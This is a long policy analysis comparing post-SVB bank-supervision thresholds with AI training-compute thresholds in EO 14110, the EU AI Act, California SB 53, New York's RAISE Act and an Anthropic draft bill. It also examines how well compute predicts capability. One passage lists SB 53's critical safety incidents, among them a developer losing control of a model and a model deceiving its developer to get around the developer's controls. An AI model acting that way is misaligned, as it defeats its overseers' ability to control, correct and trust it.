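The Inspector General published three findings in September 2023. Regional supervisors had not adapted their approach as SVB became larger and more complex. The Fed had handled SVB's transfer to the large-bank group badly. Examiners in that group had then paid too little attention to how rising interest rates were affecting the bank's bonds. All seven of the Inspector General's recommendations concern how the Fed supervises banks, and none would change a threshold.

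The transfer went badly partly because the threshold was so sharp. SVB had more than $100 billion in assets in December 2020 and was planning to buy another bank, so it was clearly going to enter Category IV soon. But the Fed did not start assembling the new supervisory team until SVB's average assets formally crossed the threshold in June 2021, and the team was not complete until August 2022. In the meantime, SVB's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion. Fed officials told both inquiries that they had wanted to avoid seeming to apply the stricter standards early. No bank had made this transfer since the Dodd-Frank standards came in, and supervisors had no written guidance on how to manage it.

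Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, reads the OIG's report as a rebuttal of Barr. The firm argues that the Inspector General blamed tailoring only for weaker supervision during the short period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. If so, stricter rules for all banks above $100 billion would be the wrong remedy. The firm argues that such rules would also push middle-sized banks to merge to spread the cost.

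Davis Polk describes the OIG's text fairly, but SVB's time under the regional group was not short. It lasted from January 2018 to June 2021, about two-thirds of the period that the OIG examined. Regional examiners rated SVB's liquidity "strong", the top grade, as late as May 2021. When the new team found serious weaknesses that autumn and proposed downgrades, the Fed put off the decision for six months, partly because the earlier ratings were so recent. Tailoring also affected supervision above $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the Fed's senior supervisors heard in September 2022 that SVB received fewer examination resources than other large banks because it was in the lowest tailoring group. The OIG also had no reason to consider the LCR shortfall, because its task was to assess supervision, not the rules.

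*The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, raises a better objection. Examiners carried out only limited reviews of SVB's liquidity partly because they had already rated it "strong", so the light treatment came from a mistaken judgement as well as from the bank's size. Examiners had noted in March 2019 that SVB's funding was concentrated and potentially volatile, but they still gave the bank the top grade for liquidity, which no threshold required them to do.

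The evidence for a change in culture is even weaker. Staff told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. The reviewers found no formal policy requiring this and acknowledged that the effect of the pressure was hard to judge. Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision when the Fed wrote the tailoring rule, replied that he had told staff to focus on dangers such as interest-rate and liquidity risk rather than routine matters. Davis Polk notes that outsiders cannot check this without a transcript. bankregblog also doubts that supervisors were much bolder before 2017. It cites an OIG review of banks that failed between 2009 and 2011, which found that examiners had also seen problems and acted too late.

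SVB's supervisory record supports one of Quarles's points. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In the Federal Reserve's list, six concern liquidity, one concerns interest-rate risk, and about half concern computer systems, data security and outside suppliers. The latter are real risks for a bank, but they did not cause SVB's failure, and managers with 31 findings to answer may not have known which mattered most.

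The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued its *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* in April 2023, on the same day as Barr's review, according to Cleary Gottlieb and RegReport. In June 2023, Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, called for an independent inquiry. She announced its first results in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). She has since said that supervisors knew of SVB's main vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

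Barr and Bowman agree that supervisors saw important problems and acted too slowly, but they draw opposite lessons for the thresholds. Barr wanted to apply the rule on unrealised losses to more banks and to consider doing the same with the liquidity ratios. Bowman plans to raise the size thresholds, as Berry reported. She told Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, that the findings support her proposals for how supervisors report problems. Each vice chair commissioned an inquiry and then cited it for a policy they already favoured. Slow supervisors are a reason to improve supervision, but also a reason to rely more on fixed rules that apply without anyone's decision, so the shared finding does not settle where the thresholds should be.

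### Congress's choices and the Fed's

Where tailoring did harm, the 2018 act was only partly responsible. Its exemption for banks below $100 billion spared SVB the Fed's stress tests in 2020 and 2021 and the early capital plans. The Fed could not have kept those requirements under the same authority.

Regulators made the other decisions at their own discretion. EGRRCPA did not require the Fed to move its boundary for large-bank supervision to $100 billion or to assign fewer examiners to a bank that was doubling in size. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC decided in 2019 to stop using $10 billion in foreign exposure as a trigger for the full LCR. The Fed kept its general safety powers, and from June 2021 it could have restored any of the enhanced standards for SVB by order.

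The OIG's interviews show why officials went further than the law required. One Fed official recalled that the Board had taken the act as a message to reduce the burden of supervision as well as regulation, and to be much less intense with banks below $100 billion. Another said the resulting approach was closer to the one used for small banks, and that a $95 billion bank was treated much like a $10 billion one. Alexa Philo, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who now works for a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, told Fortune (2023) that the Fed could tighten its rules again without Congress. This is true of most of the relief SVB received after it passed $100 billion, but the Fed could not remove the exemption SVB had before then without Congress.

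### Which information was missing?

Because of the higher thresholds, some information about SVB was never produced and more was delayed. But by mid-2022 supervisors had the facts that best predicted the failure, and investors could see many of them too.

Because of the 2018 act and the 2019 rules, three kinds of information were missing. Nobody collected results from Fed stress tests in 2020, 2021 and 2022, or from the bank's own tests after 2018. The holding company never wrote a resolution plan, although the bank filed one with the FDIC in December 2022. Investors never saw an official liquidity coverage ratio (LCR). The stress tests would probably have tested for the wrong danger. A published LCR would have been the most useful of the missing items, because it would have shown uninsured depositors and shareholders a figure below 100% a year before the run.

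Supervisors received other information late, including monthly liquidity data, which SVB began to send in January 2022. SVB's first thorough liquidity examination started only in August 2021, when the large-bank group brought in specialists. They found basic faults within weeks. SVB's internal stress test assumed that its deposits would behave like those of very different banks, and its plan for raising cash in an emergency relied on sources it had not tried. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* points out that these faults broke guidance for banks of every size as well as the stricter standards for large ones. Regional examiners could have found and challenged them years earlier without any enhanced standard. The threshold delayed the examination because it kept SVB with a smaller and less specialised team.

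The most serious failures involved data that supervisors had but did not use. SVB's revised internal liquidity test became binding in July 2022, and the bank failed it immediately. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day stress, and at the end of September it was about $23 billion short over 90 days. The law required SVB to hold enough liquid assets for the 30-day stress. Supervisors still accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" and continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. Barr's reviewers concluded that supervisors should have ordered the bank to raise more cash immediately.

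In October SVB's managers changed the assumptions in the test instead. Two of the changes reduced the liquidity that the bank needed on paper, one by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. Supervisors knew of this and planned to look into it in 2023. The 2019 rules did contribute here, because they had removed the one liquidity measure whose assumptions a bank cannot rewrite. Brainard's dissent had raised a similar concern about buffers that banks calculate themselves. Supervisors had also been reassured that SVB appeared to satisfy the 70% version of the ratio, but the same data would have shown a shortfall under the full version.

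Anyone could work out the losses on SVB's bonds from its quarterly Call Reports, including losses on bonds it meant to keep to maturity. In June 2022 the Fed's surveillance staff named SVB as one of the banks with the largest unrealised losses and warned that such banks might have to sell at a loss if depositors left. They also put SVB's parent company on a watch list. Investors were uneasy too, and the company's share price fell by almost 30% after a call with them that autumn.

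SVB's examiners did not change course. They had known for years that the bank had been breaking its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but they did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022. In August 2022, two months after the surveillance warning, they wrote to the bank that its large holdings of cash and government-backed securities offset some of the risk of its rapid growth. They also began drafting an agreement that would commit its directors to fix their risk management, but still had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later. They had scheduled a full review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023.

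## Which AI developers must report, and how is the compute counted?

SVB's supervisors had years of regular filings from the bank, though they made poor use of them. No federal rule required comparable reports from AI developers until President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

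The order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general level, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported on training runs under way and those planned for the next six months. The bureau thought that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule, so the quarterly reports never began. California's SB 53 uses the same number as the order's general threshold and the same phrase,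 "integer or floating-point operations".

### The laws that replaced it

The European Union had meanwhile chosen a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than one would expect from its training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be just as capable as those above it. The American laws have no such procedure for individual cases.

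| Law and tier | Training compute | Revenue condition | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23, as a guideline | None | 2 August 2025 | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | 2 August 2025 | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
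| California SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10^26 | None | 1 January 2026 | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | 1 January 2026 | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models |
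| New York RAISE Act, frontier developers | More than 10^26 | None | 1 January 2027 | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and file ownership details with a new state office |

The EU's duties are being phased in. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and companies that had put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act through a package called the digital omnibus. The proposal mainly concerned the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and did not change the 10^25 presumption.

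New York changed its law more thoroughly. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's. The amendments replaced the training-cost threshold with one based on the developer's revenue.

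Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and in rules abroad. It describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Governments that share this view still set compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

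### Who falls into California's two tiers

Under California's definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, a model must exceed the compute threshold and also be a foundation model, meaning that it is trained on broad data, designed to be general, and adaptable to many tasks. The act would not cover a system that plays only chess, however much compute its training used. It also would not cover a narrow model of DNA sequences, which the executive order would have covered above 10^23 operations.

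The developer must also have used the computation itself, or intend to. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it for anyone to download, and a start-up then adapts it with another 10^22. The start-up's model is above the threshold, but the start-up is not a frontier developer because it performed only the last 10^22 operations itself. A company that intends to pass 10^26 becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training.

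The revenue test for the higher tier uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that earned $450 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 would therefore become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. Affiliates' revenue counts too, even if it doesn't come from AI, so a laboratory with no revenue of its own could already qualify if its parent company sold $10 billion worth of cars. The test measures whether somebody in the group can pay for compliance.

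The tiers differ more in practice than the table suggests, because California's Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish its reports and disclose incidents, but the act sets no such penalty for failing to do so.

The incident reports also cover less than their name implies. Counsel Stack's text lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

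- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

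A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model but had not yet used it, the theft would not be a critical safety incident under the first definition. Banks, by contrast, report their condition every quarter even when nothing has gone wrong. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the risk summaries that large developers, but not smaller frontier developers, must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three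 months.

### Six operations per parameter per token

To know whether it has crossed a compute threshold, a developer has to estimate a number that no instrument reads off directly. The usual rule of thumb for the original run can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text.

The six comes from two stages of computation. When the model processes a token, it multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, for two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, including those that relate each token to earlier ones, which grow when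 the model trains on long documents.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these N means the active parameters. A model might have one trillion parameters in total but use 200 billion of them at a time. Trained on 50 trillion tokens, it takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

This is six times the EU's threshold and 60% of the American one. Mistakenly using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 3 × 10^26, well above both.

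A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of top speed they achieve. Suppose the same developer uses 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed. They complete 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second and need about 87 days to reach 6 × 10^25 operations. The weak point is the 40% figure, since a developer that assumed 35% for the same 87 days would get about 5.3 × 10^25.

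The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method and allow an error of up to 30%. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. An error of this size can change the legal status of a model near the threshold, but not of one that took 10^27 operations.

The American laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by training with whole-number arithmetic. The laws also count a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one, although chips can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer digits.

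### What goes into the total

The original training run used to account for nearly all of the computation, so it hardly mattered whether a law counted anything else. It matters much more when developers use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning. California's law also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The preamble to the EU's act instead counts the computation used in any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before release. Its examples include the original run, fine-tuning, and synthetic data generation, in which another AI model writes training material.

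Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model adds reinforcement learning that uses 80% as much compute as the original run, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. The total rises to 1.08 × 10^26, and the company becomes a frontier developer under California law.

Reinforcement learning, however, uses compute both to generate attempts at a task and to learn from them. Generating takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning takes the usual six. If the model learns from every token it generates, the total is eight operations per active parameter per token, and 4.8 × 10^25 operations are enough for about 30 trillion tokens.

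| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original run on 50 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Learning from 30 trillion tokens of attempts | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating those attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The company crosses the American threshold only if the compute used to generate the model's attempts counts. SB 53 is most naturally read as including it, since a model cannot learn from attempts it has not made. But the definition does not say whether this compute counts, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

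Synthetic data can make the same difference in Europe. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. If the developer used a larger model with 200 billion active parameters to generate five trillion of those tokens, that took another 2 × 10^24 operations. The EU counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the smaller model is presumed to pose systemic risk. California's definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer there could argue that generating the text was neither part of the original training run nor a modification of an earlier model.

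None of the rules count the computation used to answer users' questions after release, because it does not change the model. The Commission's guidelines also exclude work that only tests a model. California's wording appears to exclude abandoned runs and small experiments, even when the developer learned a great deal from them. The total therefore covers only the computation used to make one model, and it can be much smaller than all the computation the developer used for research.

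### Who does the sum, and who checks it

Under each of these laws, the developer calculates its own training compute. The EU comes closest to checking the figure. A provider must state the computing resources used for training in its technical documentation, and the Commission's AI Office can request that documentation, ask for further information and evaluate the model. A provider that understated its total would risk detection, although an official would first need some reason to ask.

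California does not require a developer to publish its compute total or send it to the state. If a company concludes that it used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, it need not file a report, and the state has no routine way to learn how it reached that figure. Outsiders can make rough estimates from a model's size, its speed and what is known about the developer's data centres, but for closed models these are seldom accurate enough to tell 9.6 × 10^25 from 1.08 × 10^26.

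A developer's own engineers calculate its training compute and choose the method and assumptions, and California does not require anyone else to confirm the result. Large banks, by contrast, report total assets from accounts that follow common definitions, and outside auditors and government examiners check those accounts.

This weakness has mattered little so far because the best-known developers are well above the thresholds and don't dispute that they are covered. It would matter more if lawmakers imposed heavier duties at the same thresholds, or moved the thresholds closer to the amount of compute that more companies use.

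### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had been circulating the text in Congress. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, the 37-page document defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained such a model or started to. The draft combines this compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test in a two-tier structure.

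The duties would go well beyond those in SB 53. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to suspend a dangerous one for an initial 45 days. States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The document was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

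David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's threshold the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the rules would favour established companies because large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article also puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

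Most of the other critics instead thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would find it very hard to block a model. He preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. That bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the discussion draft with the state laws. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state law.

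Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He focused on safety advocates' complaints about issues such as the override of state law and the burden of proof for blocking a model. He also called the draft a translation of policy ideas the company had been promoting for months.

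Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, includes an answer to Sacks. It proposes that the rules apply only to models above 10^25 operations whose developers also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt no matter how much computation its model took. Anthropic had used similar reasoning a year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53 and praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies.

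The June proposal's rules applied only to companies that met both the compute and revenue tests. In the draft, compute alone makes a company a frontier developer, as in California, but the threshold is a tenth of California's. Sacks is therefore right that the definition could reach start-ups. How much this would burden them depends on which duties apply to the lower tier. Rijo's summary places the main duties, including safety plans and outside evaluation, on the biggest laboratories, which suggests that most of the burden would fall only on companies that also meet the revenue test.

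The cost of a training run suggests how many companies could reach a threshold of 10^25 operations. A chip that averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to perform that many. If renting it costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, compared with about $140 million for a run at California's threshold. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and computation tends to get cheaper as chips improve. This supports the word "eventually" in Sacks's warning. His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because most software companies use or adapt other firms' models and never pay for a large training run.

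Whether those companies stay outside a federal law would depend on how it defines a developer. California's definition covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A federal law without this condition could treat a small firm as a frontier developer for fine-tuning a large open model. Keeping the condition would answer much of Sacks's objection without changing the threshold. The EU has applied a threshold of 10^25 operations since August 2025 with no revenue test, so if a start-up trains a model above that level and offers it in Europe, the model is already presumed to pose systemic risk there.

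## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is useful only if models above it can generally do more than models below it. In 2024, when the EU had just adopted its threshold and the American executive order was still in force, researchers disagreed about how far this was true. Developers have since found several ways to make a model more capable without a larger training run, and researchers can now check both sides' claims against outside estimates of training compute.

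### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the best measure then available for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. They reasoned from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (the size of its errors when predicting text) falls as developers train it with more compute. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can cause more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. These links are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

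They also gave practical reasons for using compute. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, so a duty to protect the model from theft can start before the model exists, whereas capability tests require a model to test. Cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing its data or code. With a given design and training method, a developer cannot cut compute without making the model worse, but it might lower the model's score on a particular test with little loss of real ability. Because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out start-ups and universities.

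Two assumptions about the future supported this case. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in the original training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and no more than 14% for any large model that they knew of. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) took the opposite view. Cohere develops language models, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the paper drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research laboratory. The paper argued that capability also depends on the quality of the training text, the model's design and the work developers do after the original training run. It added that risk also depends on other factors, such as where people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe. Doctors use a threshold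 for low birth weight because the link between weight and harm is direct and well measured, and Cohere saw no such link between compute and harm.

Its main evidence was that small models were beating large ones. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B (the numbers are parameters in billions). But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. These comparisons are therefore better evidence against parameters as a proxy than against compute. Cohere also thought that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations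 to train, about twice the EU's threshold.

### What the later estimates show

Compute predicts capability well when the training method stays the same. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the relationship between compute and test scores in eight Llama 3 models to forecast how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times as much compute in the original training run. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months of one another, too short a time for its methods to change much. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the forecast.

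Training compute tracks capability much less closely when models come from different companies and years. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability score, which can be compared with its estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
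| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

GPT-4 is by far the weakest of the six models but is above the EU's compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which has the second-highest score, is below that threshold. Only Grok 4 exceeds the American threshold. It used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored roughly the same.

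These estimates could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction for Grok 4 and GPT-5, and by a factor of 10 for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *AI models*. Grok 4 would still have used more compute than Kimi K2.5 if only one of the two estimates were off by its full margin. A developer can also train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work, so Kimi K2.5 may be less capable in ordinary use than its score suggests.

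The largest models have also not always been the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 56 over the same period.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That conclusion concerns a company's whole computing budget, including experiments, while the legal totals for a single model leave out most experiments. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data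 insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### Better algorithms and better data

Developers can reach the same capability with less compute by improving the model's design, better balancing the number of parameters against the amount of training text, or using cleaner text. Researchers usually call these improvements algorithmic progress and measure it by how many times less compute a given capability takes each year.

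One method is to choose a capability score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly that compute falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that it fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but warned that the method was quite unreliable because it had so few models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, arrived at a factor of 60 a year using a weighted average and 16 using the median.

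Other estimates are much lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: an Epoch finding that the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year; a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and a threefold yearly rate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The three rates are similar, but the third gives the other two only limited support because it measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train one.

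Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found published estimates and error margins ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess, which counts later training as well as the original run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The effect of a fixed threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, after t years it takes 10^26 ÷ r^t operations.

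| Annual fall | After one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, a developer could, two years later, match a model trained at the American threshold with a run just above the European one. At the tenfold rate, the matching run would use a tenth of the compute at the European threshold.

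The cost falls even faster, because chips also improve. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million in rented chips. Two years later, at the threefold rate, the equivalent run would cost about $15 million at the same chip prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would bring the cost down to about $7 million. At the tenfold rate, with the same improvement in chips, it would be roughly $600,000. Heim and Koessler's point that a compute threshold spares small developers therefore weakens over time, and the threshold becomes a poorer guide to which developers can build a dangerous model.

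A company with a small budget may not benefit as much as the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the gap keeps widening, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23, though that is a long extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18. But if the biggest improvements mainly help large runs, some of what looks like steady invention comes from developers training ever larger models.

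Ho also doubts that new designs alone could explain such rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are broadly similar. He attributes much of the difference to better training data. For a regulator, the cause matters less than the fact that developers can get more and more capability from the same number of operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower their thresholds in response, and that compute-based rules would stop working altogether if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

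### Reinforcement learning after the main run

According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for the original training run as for everything after it, which fits Heim and Koessler's figure of 1%. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Training after the original run then became far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that developers could now reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the original run.

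In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on the original run and $2 million on later training could cut the original run to $20 million and keep later training at $2 million, reducing the total about ninefold with no loss of performance. The laws in California and the EU count later training, but this does not correct the problem because they count all operations equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one spent on the original run.

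Later training did not stay at 1% of the original run either. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of the original run to 10% after four months and equal the original run after eight. A regulator that had followed Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore later training would then miss half of the total training compute.

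The change was also abrupt, although Heim and Koessler had expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift slowly. According to Epoch AI, the highest capability score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a stronger model with a smaller training run. Each earlier version of GPT was about a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the news site Transformer. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model and, under competitive pressure, had little time to repeat the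 process on a larger one.

If GPT-4.5 took ten times the compute of GPT-4, as tmychow assumes, it used about 2 × 10^26 operations. GPT-5 is more capable, but its estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations would put it below the American threshold, which GPT-4.5 would exceed. If California's law had been in force, OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. But if the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not have covered it.

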